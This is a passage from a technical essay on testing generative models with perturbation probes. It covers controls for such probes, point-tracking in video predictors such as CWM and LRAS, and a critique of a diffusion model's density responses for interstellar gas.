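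An edit can disturb dozens of properties of a picture, whereas the BERT test tracked only one unwanted change. The tester should report the lowest selectivity as well as the average, because if nine properties score 1.0 and a tenth scores 0.2, the average is still 0.92. The tester should measure selectivity in the edited input, not in the generated picture. Canby and colleagues also trained the classifiers they used for measurement on separate data, in which the two properties were independent.

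### When a real response goes missing

An edit that is correct in the input file may never reach the part of the model that would respond to it. For example, if a pipeline shrinks each conditioning image by averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, a one-pixel dot 160 grey levels brighter than its surroundings becomes a pixel only 10 levels brighter. The tester should compare what the model receives with and without the edit, after all resizing and encoding.

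In diffusion models, the effect of an edit depends on when it is made. Chen and colleagues found that the main object's position took shape very early, and that changing the activations late in the process could not effectively move it. Altering the first 5 of 15 steps was enough to move the object, and altering more had almost no further effect. A tester who changed a prompt halfway through might wrongly conclude that the model can't put the object anywhere else. Repeating the edit at several steps would reveal the mistake.

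An edit can also have no effect because the same information appears elsewhere in the picture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar problem inside networks, where disabling one part may change nothing because another part compensates. If the tester moves a street lamp but not its reflection in the wet road, the model may keep the old shadow because of the reflection. The tester can check this by moving the lamp and the reflection separately, then together. If the shadow moves only when both do, either cue alone was enough to keep it in place.

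The readout sometimes misses a response that is present. The simplest check is to add the expected response by hand. The tester takes 100 unedited outputs, paints each shadow 0.38 m longer, and runs the readout. A failure to detect a change in the real test is informative if the readout detects 95 of these 100 changes, but not if it detects only 30. Repeating this with smaller changes gives a detection limit, so the tester can report, for example, that "any lengthening was below 0.2 m" instead of "no response".

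A readout can also discard an important part of the response, such as its sign. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the values in some saliency maps, the maps stayed similar to the originals as they randomised the network. When they included the signs, the correlation with the original maps fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Similarly, a readout based on absolute differences gives the same value whether a patch got brighter or darker by a given amount.

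### Abilities that a prompt does not evoke

A model may be able to produce the right picture but fail to do so when prompted in the usual way. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) showed this by tracking small diffusion models through training.

They generated pictures of circles, 32 × 32 pixels in size, and trained the models on large red, large blue and small red ones, with 2,048 pictures of each kind. The conditioning input was a list of numbers giving the colour and size. The models never saw a small blue circle. At points throughout training, Park and colleagues requested one in three ways and used a classifier to check the colour and size in the result:

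- Ordinary prompting gave the model the numbers for "small" and "blue".
- Overprompting exaggerated the colour. If ordinary blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in red, green and blue, they went as far as (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).
- The internal intervention altered the network's own representation of the request, adding some of its "blue" component and subtracting some of its "large" component.

With ordinary prompting, some of the five training runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, while others never did. With overprompting or the internal intervention, all five produced small blue circles after about 6,000 steps.

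Earlier versions of the model serve as a control for the possibility that the stronger methods forced out a small blue circle that the model could not otherwise have made. For overprompting, Park and colleagues also reported the best of five strengths, which favours that method. But the same methods, with the same choice of strengths, failed before about 6,000 steps, which makes it much more likely that the model itself had changed. Two quite different methods also agree on when this happened, which further supports this explanation.

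Park and colleagues also took the part of the finished model that encodes the request and put it into versions from earlier in training. In some runs, ordinary prompts then worked at about the same point in training as the other methods. In those runs, the rest of the network could apparently already draw the circle but did not yet receive the request in a usable form. The swap didn't help in other runs, so this can't be the full explanation.

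The effect also appeared with photographs of celebrities. Park and colleagues trained a model without any pictures of women wearing hats. After 2 million training steps, the model still had not learned to produce them from ordinary prompts, but an internal intervention began to work after roughly 500,000. This result is less clear than the one with circles, and most of the evidence comes from very simple pictures, so it does not establish that a model has a hidden ability every time a prompt fails.

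If shadows don't lengthen when a prompt includes "sunset", that is evidence about how the model responds to that word. To argue that the model cannot draw long shadows at all, the tester would need to try other wordings, stronger requests and, where possible, changes inside the network. Even if changing the network produces long shadows, the first result still holds, because people using ordinary prompts will still get the wrong shadow.

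### Positive controls

A probe's results are easier to judge if the tester has seen the probe succeed on a positive control, which is a model whose structure the tester already knows. A working probe should find that structure.

The easiest control to build is an ordinary program. For the shadow test, a tester can write a small renderer that draws a 2 m post and its shadow according to the formula, then add noise and compression so that the output resembles the generator's. A second program can draw shadows of random length. If the probe gives both programs similar scores, there is no point in running it on a neural network. Mixing their outputs so that 25%, 50% or 75% of the shadows follow the formula also shows how the score changes when a model has only partly learned the rule.

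A trained model is a harder and more realistic test. Yona and Greenfeld built such a test by placing two photographs side by side, for example a cup of espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from the group of classes that included espresso, never from the group that included baboon. A network could do well only by using one photograph and ignoring the other, so they knew which photograph a correct saliency map should highlight. Both methods they tested highlighted it. The circles of Park and colleagues could serve a similar purpose for generators, because the experimenters set every property of each picture.

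With enough small models, the tester can estimate how strongly a positive result supports the presence of the structure. For example, if the probe gives a positive result for 18 of 20 models trained on correct shadows and 3 of 20 trained on shuffled ones, a positive result is 6 times as likely (0.90/0.15) when the structure is present. If the tester initially gave a new model a 10% chance of having the structure, a positive result raises that to 40%, so the structure is still more likely to be absent than present.

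These figures apply to the large model only if the small ones resemble it. A renderer with one clean rule is an easy case, while a large generator may follow the rule in some scenes and use shortcuts in others. A model can also reach the right answer through the wrong mechanism, as with Liu and Chen's hidden pathways in language models, so the test models should include some built to use shortcuts. A probe that fails on the easy cases needs fixing before anyone uses it on harder ones.

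| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding control |
|---|---|---|
| The output changes by the same factor as the input | The model copies its input | Compare with a copy or linear baseline, using an edit for which they should differ |
| The response stays near the edit, whatever the edit is | The network's wiring | Run the probe on an untrained network or one trained on shuffled data |
| Many unrelated edits give the same response | General sensitivity to disturbance | Rank the real edit among several placebos |
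| A probe with a trained part finds the property everywhere | The trained part supplies the answer | Train the same part on a model without the structure |
| The response comes with other unexpected changes | Low selectivity | Measure other properties in the edited input |
| There is no response at any strength | The edit is incomplete or does not reach the model | Measure completeness, and compare the inputs after resizing and encoding |
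| Changing one cue has no effect | Another cue carries the same information | Change the cues separately and together |
| The pictures look different but the score does not change | The readout is too coarse | Add the expected response by hand and check that the readout finds it |
| An ordinary prompt fails | The prompt does not evoke the ability | Try stronger requests and internal interventions, and repeat them on earlier versions of the model |
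| The probe finds nothing in any model | The probe does not work | Run it on a model with known structure |

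## Worked case: following a small mark through a video model

The example of the red dot on the toy car's door simplifies a real method. Since 2023, a group at Stanford has added small marks to video frames and recorded where a model's prediction puts them. The group mainly wants to measure motion without labelled training data, but its results are also some of the best evidence on how perturbation probes behave. People can watch a video and click where a point has moved, which gives a reference independent of the model. The group has also tried several marks on one model, and one procedure on several models.

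### A predictor that separates appearance from motion

Bear and colleagues' approach, Counterfactual World Modeling (CWM), depends on an unusual way of training a next-frame predictor. They cut two nearby frames into small square patches and gave the network all of the first frame but only a random 1% of the second, which would be about ten patches in a frame of 1,024. The network learned to fill in the rest.

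Ten patches show very little of the scene, so the network has to get the scene's appearance from the first frame and use the patches to infer how things moved. This is possible because, over about a quarter of a second, most of the next frame is made of pieces of the previous one in slightly different places. In a clip of a horse and rider, revealing one patch of background made the prediction follow the camera's pan. A second patch put the horse and rider roughly in place, and later patches corrected details such as the legs.

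The probe relies on this training mask, the rule for which patches to hide. A mark on the first frame changes only its appearance. The second frame's patches contain the information about motion, and the tester doesn't change them, so the mark should move with the surface under it.

In *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling*, Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the same procedures to VideoMAE, a similar network whose training mask treats all frames alike. They retrained it with CWM's patch size and number of frames to make the comparison fair. When they shifted a few patches to simulate a moving object, CWM's predictions had an FID of 25.4, compared with 166.3 for VideoMAE, where lower means closer to real images. VideoMAE's pictures were blurry and the objects didn't move properly. The gap was much smaller for motion estimates from marks, with error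 scores of 46.8 for CWM and 54.9 for VideoMAE. By then the group was revealing 10% of the second frame instead of 1%, and later versions have kept that figure.

### Reading motion and occlusion

As in the toy-car example, the tester takes the difference between the predictions with and without the mark. The estimated motion is the distance from the mark to the highest peak in that difference. A map of these estimates for every point in the frame is called optical flow.

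One of the revealed patches may cover the place where the mark should land. That patch comes from the real second frame, which has no mark, so the mark disappears. With 10% of patches revealed, this should happen about one time in ten. To correct for this, Bear and colleagues repeat the probe with different random patches and average the results. With three random sets, the chance that all three cover the spot is 1 in 1,000.

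A mark should also disappear when the surface under it moves behind something. The difference map then shows only a weak, diffuse response, so the tester can report the point as hidden whenever the peak is below some threshold. However, the response is also weak when the predictor has lost a mark that should still be visible. Averaging over several sets of patches removes one cause of such losses, but it doesn't help when the predictor smooths away an odd-looking dot.

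Bear and colleagues also describe a version of the probe without a visible dot, which uses the derivative of the predictor. Let J(i, j, k, l) be the rate at which the prediction at (k, l) changes when the first frame changes very slightly at (i, j). This array is the predictor's Jacobian, and for a 256 × 256 frame it has about 4.3 billion entries, though standard software can work with it without computing them one at a time. The motion that brought a surface to (k, l) is then

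$$\text{flow}(k,l) = (k,l) - \arg\max_{(i,j)} J(i,j,k,l)$$

If the prediction at column 52 depends most strongly on column 40 of the first frame, the surface moved 12 columns. If no place in the first frame has much influence on the prediction at (k, l), the surface there has just come into view. This version therefore detects surfaces as they appear, while the dot method detects when they disappear.

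The derivative avoids the problem of edits that look fake, but it describes only the effect of infinitely small edits. The rule "response = d + d(d − 1)(d − 2)" from the first section has a slope of 3 at zero, which would predict a response of 3 to an edit of strength 1, but the actual response is 1. A network's derivative can be just as poor at predicting its response to a visible dot.

### How the scores work

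Most of the later results use TAP-Vid, a benchmark of videos with labelled points. Its DAVIS part has 30 real videos of 34 to 104 frames, and people marked where each point went and when it was out of sight. Its Kubric part is computer-generated, so the correct positions are known exactly. In the usual protocol, a method gets the frame in which a point first appears and has to find it in every later frame. These are the main measures, with frames scaled to 256 × 256 pixels:

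- **Average distance**, or endpoint error, is the mean distance in pixels between the predicted and labelled positions.
- **Position accuracy** is the share of visible points within 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels of the label, averaged over the five limits.
- **Occlusion accuracy** is the share of points correctly reported as visible or hidden.
- **Average Jaccard** combines position and visibility. It divides the correct answers by the sum of correct answers, misses and false reports, and averages the result over the same five limits.

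Suppose a point is visible in 80 frames and hidden in 20. A method reports it as visible in 75 of the 80, and puts it within 4 pixels of the label in 60 of those. It also reports the point as visible in 5 of the 20 hidden frames. That makes 60 correct answers, 20 misses and 20 false reports (15 in the wrong place and 5 for a hidden point), so the Jaccard score at 4 pixels is 60/(60 + 20 + 20), or 60%. A visible point reported in the wrong place counts twice, as a miss and as a false report, which is one reason the scores below look low.

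Occlusion accuracy is easy to misread because most points are visible most of the time. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Motion Concepts by Optimizing Counterfactuals*, Stojanov, Wendt and colleagues (2025) tested the original CWM probe on frames that were always five apart. Its occlusion accuracy was 88.90%, slightly above the 88.85% of their own improved method. But the original probe hardly detected hidden points. Its F1 score for them, which gives no credit for calling visible points visible, was 5.41, compared with 44.17 for the improved method.

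### What the colour of the mark does to the score

Early versions of the probe used a plain coloured square. Stojanov and colleagues noticed that the square sometimes vanished or stayed behind when the object moved. They tried three kinds of mark on the same predictor and at the same resolution, 512 × 512. For each reading, they averaged over three random sets of patches, then zoomed in twice around the estimated position to refine it.

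| Mark | Average Jaccard | Average distance (pixels) | Position accuracy (%) | F1 for hidden points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 21.37 | 18.25 | 36.31 | 27.21 |
| Green square | 30.44 | 12.72 | 47.37 | 19.10 |
| Learned mark | 40.51 | 9.72 | 58.57 | 50.06 |

Changing the square from red to green raised the Jaccard score by more than 40% in the same model. A tester who used only red would have found about half as much ability as one who used the learned marks. But green was worse than red at detecting hidden points.

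The rest of the procedure matters too. At 256 × 256, with one set of patches and no zooming, the red, green and learned marks scored 15.00, 19.91 and 21.85. The learned marks led green by only 2 points, and their average distance was slightly worse. With the learned marks at the settings in the table, the Jaccard score was 32.85 when 2% of the second frame was revealed, 40.51 at 10% and 43.28 at 40%. It fell slightly to 42.78 at 50%, as one would expect if more of the revealed patches were covering the mark's destination.

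The learned marks, part of a method called Opt-CWM, are soft round spots whose colour and size depend on the point. Nobody labels any motion for the training, which works as follows:

1. A small network takes the predictor's internal features at the chosen point and sets the colour and spread of the spot.
2. The predictor, whose weights stay fixed, runs with and without the spot. The peak of the difference gives an estimated motion. To make training possible, a weighted average of positions stands in for the single highest one.
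3. A second predictor receives the first frame and a few of these estimated motions, but no pixels from the second frame. It tries to produce the second frame.
4. The error in that picture trains both the second predictor and the network that designs the spots.

If the estimated motions are wrong, the second predictor lacks the information it needs to place the objects correctly. Choosing different spots can therefore reduce its error only if those spots give correct readings.

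The network that designs the spots is a trained part of this probe, so it might supply some of the answer. It uses features computed from the first frame and the revealed patches of the second, which can contain information about motion. In principle, it could learn to choose spots that produce a peak in the right place without the predictor moving anything there.

That seems unlikely to explain much of the score. The network controls only a single smooth spot at a fixed position, and the unaltered predictor determines the location of the peak. The green square, which involves no training, scored 30.44, close to the 30.64 scored by SMURF, a network built and trained specifically to estimate flow without labels. The score also depends on the predictor. At 256 × 256, Opt-CWM scored 37.00 with the standard predictor and between 15.23 and 34.06 with predictors trained under more symmetric masks.

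This leaves the 10-point gap between green and learned marks uncertain. It probably arises because the learned marks look more natural to the predictor. Training the same spot-designing network on a predictor with random weights, as Du and colleagues did with their adapters, would test this directly.

### Three properties that make a model readable

In *Taming generative video models for zero-shot optical flow extraction*, Kim, Aw and colleagues (2025) asked whether the probe would work on video models not designed for it. Their mark was a white Gaussian spot with a standard deviation of 2 pixels.

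They began with CWM itself, whose predictions are blurry because training on squared error makes it average the possible outcomes. If a dot 160 grey levels brighter than its surroundings could land on any of four pixels with equal probability, CWM predicts four faint dots, each only 40 levels brighter. Blur also leaves small differences elsewhere in the frame, and one of these can be larger than the difference made by the faded dot.

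Stable Video Diffusion, an open diffusion model, makes sharp frames but can't take a few patches of the second frame as input, so Kim and colleagues anchored it to the real video by inverting the clip part of the way to noise. They then denoised it twice, once with the original first frame as the condition and once with the marked one. The model denoises a coarse latent code for the whole frame, so a small mark may be washed out or change distant parts of the picture. The two generations differed in many places where the mark should have had no effect.

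Cosmos, a model from NVIDIA, has an autoregressive version that can accept real tokens from the second frame. It works only in raster order, from top left to bottom right, and each token can depend on the whole image. Kim and colleagues tried three ways around this:

- They gave it the first 10% of the second frame's tokens, which cover a strip along the top. A strip of sky contains little information about a car below it, and the model more or less repeated the first frame.
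- They replaced a random 10% of its tokens with real ones as it generated. By the time the model had produced a tenth of the frame, it had received only about 1% of the real frame, and again it repeated the first frame.
- They gave it the whole second frame. The output matched that frame and had no mark in it, which is a reasonable thing to produce from a frame without a mark.

The last model was LRAS (Local Random Access Sequence), from the same Stanford group. It encodes each patch separately, so an edit to one patch can't alter the code for another. A pointer token before each patch gives the patch's position, which lets the model accept and generate patches in any order. It also predicts a probability for every possible token instead of an average picture. None of the other models has all three properties.

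Kim and colleagues compared those probabilities with and without the mark and selected the patch where the two distributions diverged most. This method, which they call KL-tracing, avoids the randomness of sampling and can detect a mark that the finished picture doesn't show.

| Model | Information about the second frame | Endpoint error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Video Diffusion | Partly noised latent images | 74.80 |
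| Cosmos | First 10% of tokens | 35.43 |
| Cosmos | Random 10%, inserted during generation | 37.76 |
| Cosmos | The whole frame | 66.55 |
| LRAS, pixel difference | Scattered patches | 8.48 |
| LRAS, divergence | Scattered patches | 5.08 |

These errors come from only 3% of DAVIS, and LRAS had eight rounds of zooming, while the Cosmos entries list none. Zooming is unlikely to explain the gap, though. In Stojanov and colleagues' tests, four rounds reduced the average distance from 11.98 to 8.73 pixels, far less than the difference between Cosmos and LRAS.

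A useful baseline would always predict that the point did not move. Its error would equal the average distance the points actually travelled, so comparing against it would show whether an error of 35 pixels reflects any information about motion. A model that repeats the first frame, including the mark, gives roughly the same prediction as this baseline.

On the full DAVIS set, KL-tracing had an average Jaccard of 44.16, just above the 43.41 of SEA-RAFT, a flow network trained on labelled synthetic videos. Its lead in average distance was larger, at 11.18 pixels to 20.18. Opt-CWM had already done better on both measures, reaching 47.53 and 8.73 pixels at its best settings, but it used trained marks.

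This test protocol favours the probes because flow networks like SEA-RAFT are meant for frames close together in time, and the two frames here can be dozens apart. When Stojanov and colleagues fixed the gap at five frames, SEA-RAFT scored 69.89 and Opt-CWM 69.53. On the synthetic Kubric videos, SEA-RAFT scored 75.06 and KL-tracing 65.49.

Still, a score of 44 against human labels is strong evidence that the model carries information about motion. The labels don't share the model's errors, the two runs differ only in the spot, and nothing in the probe was trained to find motion. Some of Kim and colleagues' examples, such as a point in the featureless ocean of a spinning globe, also rule out simple matching by appearance. The probe gives LRAS patches of the real second frame, so the score supports the claim that LRAS can work out from those patches how the rest of the scene moved. This is a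 narrower claim than that the model can predict motion.

### What a failed reading can mean

The error of 74.80 for Stable Video Diffusion doesn't support the opposite conclusion. The model may represent motion poorly, but its latent code may also have lost the mark, or the subtraction may have obscured it. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of fine control rather than of information about motion.

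A month after the Stanford group described LRAS as the core of a larger system, Shrivastava, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Point Prompting*, got diffusion models to carry a dot through a video quite well. They used versions of Wan and CogVideoX, both ordinary image-to-video models, without any training. They painted a red dot on the first frame and added noise to the real video until it was about half noise. The model then denoised the video, conditioned on the marked frame, and they looked for red pixels in the result.

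On its own, this worked badly. The dot usually vanished after five or six frames, since real videos rarely contain objects with a bright red dot stuck to them. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore exaggerated its effect at every denoising step:

$$\text{noise estimate} = (\lambda + 1)\,\epsilon(\text{marked frame}) - \lambda\,\epsilon(\text{original frame})$$

Here ε is the denoiser's estimate of the noise, given a first frame with or without the dot. With λ = 8, the sampler takes nine times the estimate with the dot minus eight times the estimate without it, which pushes the video away from versions without a dot. This more than doubled Wan2.1's average Jaccard on full-resolution DAVIS, from 22.03 to 48.60, with no change to the model.

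They also found that subtracting two finished videos, as the Stanford probes do, was unreliable with these models, because objects often shifted slightly between generations and every shift showed up in the difference. This could plausibly explain the poor reading from Stable Video Diffusion too, though Shrivastava and colleagues did not test that model.

The dot's colour mattered much less here than in the CWM predictor, with scores of 48.60 for red and 46.51 for blue. The test tracked only one point in each of 30 videos, so the gap may well be chance. Colours already in the scene affected the readout more. Without a step that faded natural reds in the video, the score fell to 34.86 because the program picked out other red things instead of the dot.

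Some of the remaining failures are not clearly the model's fault. In one type, the dot stays still while the object moves behind it, as dirt on a lens would. In a single frame, a red dot could be either a mark on the object or dirt on the lens. A tester who expects the dot to move with the surface has assumed one of these two reasonable interpretations, and a model that sometimes samples the other will lose points.

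The same caution applies to comparisons between models. CogVideoX scored only 24.15, and Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the gap between it and Wan to Wan's better video quality. But CogVideoX may be less likely to preserve a strange dot, and the score can't distinguish that from poorer modeling of motion.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this ambiguity most clearly in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They trained CWM-style predictors on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children, then combined two training masks with two readouts. The standard mask shows all of the first frame and 10% of the second, while the symmetric mask shows 55% of each, so both reveal the same total amount. One readout was the perturbation probe, and the other matched each point to the place in the second frame with the most similar internal features.

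The two predictors scored similarly on feature matching, but the symmetric one scored drastically worse on the perturbation probe. It had learned much of the same correspondence between frames, but its information about motion wasn't concentrated in a few patches, so small edits couldn't control the motion cleanly. A tester with only the perturbation probe would have concluded that it had learned far less. The standard mask with the perturbation probe was the best of the four combinations for flow, depth and object segments, so high scores also depend on both the training and the readout.

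### Segments and depth by the same means

The Stanford group uses other edits to extract other properties. To find an object's outline, Bear and colleagues copied one patch of a still image to a slightly different place in an otherwise blank second frame, as if that part of the scene had moved. The predictor filled in the rest of the frame, and they treated whatever moved with the patch as part of the same object.

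A moving camera would also shift a patch, and the predictor sometimes responded to a shifted patch by moving the whole scene. Bear and colleagues therefore trained a version that also receives the camera's motion, which they could set to zero. When one object sat on another, they shifted a patch on the first and held a patch on the second still. The tester's choice of patches therefore helps decide what counts as an object, which is ambiguous anyway, since a cup and its saucer can be one object or two.

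It also makes the reference hard to choose. Venkatesh and colleagues used segments from CWM to train an object detector and scored it against COCO, a dataset that labels common categories of object. The detector's average precision was 8.2, close to the 8.4 of CutLER, a leading method that also learns without labels. But the probe finds things that move together, which may not match COCO's categories, so a correct response can still count as an error. Aw and colleagues used a benchmark that defines objects as distinct, bounded things. Their predictor did about as well as versions of Mask2Former, a network trained on large numbers of human labels, and somewhat worse than SAM2, which was trained on even more.

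In *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025) extracted flow, segments and depth from one LRAS model with 7 billion parameters. For depth, they gave the model a sideways camera movement and had it generate the new view. A point's distance is inversely proportional to its shift between the two views, so if a lamp post moves 30 pixels and a house 10, the house is three times as far away. This gives only relative distances, because the model may have used any scale for the scene.

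Kotar and colleagues measured those shifts with SEA-RAFT, as they did for the segments. The depth estimates therefore use no depth labels, but they depend on SEA-RAFT, which was trained on labelled motion. SEA-RAFT can mismeasure a shift, but its errors are unlikely to produce a consistent pattern of near and far in a generated view that has none.

Aw and colleagues instead obtained depth by tracking marks between the left and right images of a real stereo pair. Their predictor picked the farther of two points more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is impressive for a model trained on children's home videos, but it is weaker evidence about three-dimensional knowledge than Kotar and colleagues' test, in which the model has to produce the shifts between the images itself. In a real stereo pair, the second image already contains those shifts, so the predictor only has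 to match points.

Their system then adds the extracted flow to the training data as a new kind of token, so that the model can predict flow directly and accept it as an instruction. This improves the model, but because its training now includes flow, good flow no longer demonstrates what it learned from predicting pixels alone. Testing that requires the version from before this step.

*Ψ-0.6* (2026), one of the newest models in this line, adds language, so a text instruction can specify how an object should move. The model predicts the resulting flow and uses that prediction to answer spatial questions, such as whether two objects would touch. *FlowBench* (2026) supplies the questions for this kind of test. *Ψ-0.6* also uses the perturbation probe's central comparison when it generates. At each token, it compares its predictions with and without the instruction and amplifies the difference,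 much as Shrivastava and colleagues did with their red dot. The evaluation of *Ψ-0.6* includes the baseline that KL-tracing lacked, a prediction that nothing moves.

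## Worked case: scaling one layer of structure in a map of interstellar gas

The marks in the video tests changed a few pixels, whereas Zhao and colleagues strengthened all the structures of one size in a map of interstellar gas. They compared a diffusion model's predictions before and after this edit and concluded that the model interpolates between statistical patterns and has not learned the physics of the gas. The edit is carefully made, but the conclusion depends on exactly what the model predicts and on whether both predictions used the same noise.

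### The model

Stars form in clouds of cold gas. Telescopes can measure the column density, the amount of gas along each line of sight, but not how far the gas extends along that line. A thin, dense sheet and a thick, diffuse cloud can have the same column density. The difference matters because dense gas collapses faster and has different chemistry.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models to Predict the Density of Molecular Clouds*, trained a diffusion model to turn a map of column density into a map of an average density along each line of sight. They simulated pairs of magnetised clouds, colliding and not colliding, at three magnetic field strengths. From these simulations they made 7,179 pairs of maps, with each map 128 × 128 pixels, and trained on 70% of the pairs. The model generates each density map in 1,000 steps, with fresh noise at each step.

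On the test maps, the model's total error was 38% of the true density. Simple formulas that convert column density to density pixel by pixel had errors of 430% to 920%.

### Splitting a map into layers

To strengthen structures of one size, the tester must first separate them from the rest. The usual wavelet method blurs the map by increasing amounts and subtracts each blurred version from the one before. This produces negative values next to sharp peaks. Fourier layers have the same problem because they consist of waves, which have troughs as well as crests.

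Suppose a row of five pixels has the values 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, and a blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. The blurred row is 0, 2.25, 4.5, 2.25, 0. Subtracting it from the original gives a layer of 0, −2.25, 4.5, −2.25, 0. If the tester triples that layer and adds it to the blurred row, the result is 0, −4.5, 18, −4.5, 0, which has an impossible negative amount of gas on each side of the peak.

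Li (2022), in *Multi-scale decomposition of astronomical maps*, avoids this with constrained diffusion decomposition. (The "diffusion" here is the spreading of heat or ink, and has nothing to do with diffusion models.) For a map I with no negative values, the method solves

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial t} = H(-\nabla^2 I)\,\nabla^2 I, \qquad t = \frac{l^2}{2}$$

Here ∇²I is the curvature of the map, which is negative at peaks and positive in hollows, and H equals 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Without H, running the equation to t = l²/2 blurs the map with a Gaussian of width l. With H, peaks still sink but hollows never fill in. Each version of the map is therefore no higher than the previous one at any pixel, so subtracting it from the previous one never gives a negative value.

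In practice, the program blurs the map slightly, keeps the smaller of the old and blurred values at each pixel, and repeats. In the five-pixel row, one step leaves 0, 0, 4.5, 0, 0 in the map and moves 0, 0, 4.5, 0, 0 into the layer. Tripling the layer and adding it back now gives 0, 0, 18, 0, 0. The layers and the final remainder always add up to the original map.

Li tried the method on two overlapping Gaussian bumps with widths of 4 and 14 pixels, and each appeared mainly in the layer for its size. In *Uncovering the multi-scale structure of dust distribution in nearby galaxies*, Tanchon, Boquien and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to infrared images of 19 galaxies because it conserves the total light and avoids the wavelet method's negative values.

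However, a single object can be spread across several layers. When Li decomposed a uniform disc, its edge went into the fine layers and its middle into the coarse ones, so strengthening a fine layer would give the disc a bright rim. Decomposing the edited map again also shows that the edit changed more than one layer. Splitting the edited row 0, 0, 18, 0, 0 puts 9 in the first layer instead of the 13.5 expected from tripling 4.5, because half of the added gas has moved to the remainder. The share will be different in the full algorithm, which takes many small steps, but the tester should measure it before claiming to have changed a single scale.

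### The test and its results

Zhao and colleagues tested the model on NGC 1333, a star-forming region in the Perseus cloud.

1. They reconstructed a three-dimensional cloud from the column density map, using the method that Li and Zhao (2025) describe in *Volume Density Mapper*. It splits the map into layers and gives each one a Gaussian depth equal to its scale on the sky.
2. They split the reconstructed cloud into layers with scales from 0.05 to 0.74 parsecs (pc). A parsec is about 3.26 light years.
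3. They multiplied one layer, I_j, by a factor f of 1.01, 1.1, 1.5 or 3:

$$I_{\text{mod}} = I_{\text{raw}} + (f-1)\,I_j$$

4. They projected the edited cloud back to a column density map, ran the model on the edited and unedited maps, and divided the first prediction by the second.

The reference is the edited reconstruction divided by the unedited one. It is above 1 wherever the edit added gas. The model's responses were different:

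- At f = 1.5, the predicted density fell where the edit had added gas. Zhao and colleagues call this the "negative response paradox".
- When they applied f = 1.5 to one layer after another, the response switched between positive and negative.
- At f = 1.1 and 1.01, a local anomaly stayed in place instead of shrinking with the edit. They call this "structural freezing" and interpret the anomaly as a hallucination from the model's training.
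- At f = 3, changes spread well beyond the area of the edit.

They argue that a model that had learned the physics would respond smoothly and always predict more density where there is more mass. They also write that the rise in the reference confirms this property of the physics. But the rise follows from the arithmetic. No layer contains negative values, so multiplying one by 1.5 can't lower the density anywhere, whether the image shows gas or something unrelated.

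The requirement is also easy to meet without any physics. Any formula in which density increases with column density will pass, including the pixel-by-pixel formulas whose errors were more than ten times those of the diffusion model. The fluid equations that Zhao and colleagues have in mind describe how gas changes over time, whereas the model estimates density from a single snapshot. The test can reveal bad density estimates, but it does not directly test whether the model learned those equations.

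### Why adding gas can lower the right answer

Xu and colleagues trained the model to predict the mass-weighted average density along each line of sight:

$$\langle n\rangle = \frac{\int n^2\,dz}{\int n\,dz}$$

This is the density around a typical atom rather than at a typical place. *A probabilistic model to estimate number densities from column densities* (Gaches and Grudić, 2024) also describes the model's training data this way. Adding thin gas to a line of sight that passes through a dense clump puts a larger share of the atoms in thin surroundings, so the average can fall.

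Take a clump with 10,000 atoms per cm³ and a depth of 0.1 pc, behind 1 pc of gas with 100 atoms per cm³. The average is

$$\frac{10{,}000^2 \times 0.1 + 100^2 \times 1}{10{,}000 \times 0.1 + 100 \times 1} = 9{,}100$$

Raising the thin gas to 150 increases the column density by 4.5%, but the average falls to 8,715. Strengthening the clump has the opposite effect. The table gives each quantity as a ratio to its value before the edit.

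| f | Column density, thin gas × f | Average density, thin gas × f | Average density, clump × f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 1.011 |
| 1.1 | 1.009 | 0.991 | 1.109 |
| 1.5 | 1.045 | 0.958 | 1.546 |
| 3 | 1.182 | 0.853 | 3.191 |

The general condition is simple for a small edit. Write the average as Q/M, where Q is the integral of n² and M is the integral of n. Suppose the edit adds a small mass m at places where the existing density averages n_a. Then M rises by m and Q rises by about 2n_a m, so the average changes by

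$$\Delta\langle n\rangle \approx \frac{m}{M}\big(2n_a - \langle n\rangle\big)$$

The average therefore falls if gas is added where the density is less than half the current average. In the example, the density there is 100 and half the average is 4,550.

Real clouds can easily meet this condition. For the Taurus cloud, Gaches and Grudić assumed a depth of 1 pc and estimated about 450 atoms per cm³ in the thin gas with one version of their method, and up to about 100,000 in the dense gas of the main filament.

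Zhao and colleagues describe the model as producing a three-dimensional density field, but it outputs a flat map of the mass-weighted average density. Their figures plot a "volume density response ratio", I_mod/I_raw, where I is the three-dimensional density in their equations. They don't explain how they turned the three-dimensional reference into the flat maps in the figures. If they used the density itself or a plain average over depth, the reference would necessarily rise, even where this model's correct output would fall. If they used the mass-weighted average, the model and the reference really do disagree.

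### Does this explain the results?

The reconstruction makes it possible to estimate which layers would lower the average. Suppose one layer with Gaussian depth w holds nearly all the gas on a line of sight, with column density S, and the edit adds a little gas to a layer with depth v. The two layers have the same centre, so

$$\langle n\rangle = \frac{S}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,w}, \qquad n_a = \frac{S}{\sqrt{2\pi(w^2+v^2)}}$$

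The condition that n_a is less than half the average becomes v² > 7w², so strengthening a layer lowers the average if that layer is more than about 2.65 times as deep as the dominant one. The widest layer in the test was about 15 times as wide as the narrowest, so a layer could easily exceed that ratio. The result is only approximate because Zhao and colleagues decomposed the cloud again after reconstructing it.

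The same four authors, including Xu, had already published a formula that behaves in the same way. *Equation vs. AI* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates the mass-weighted density by dividing the column density by a typical width. The logarithm of this width is the average of the logarithms of the layers' scales, weighted by each layer's share of the column density.

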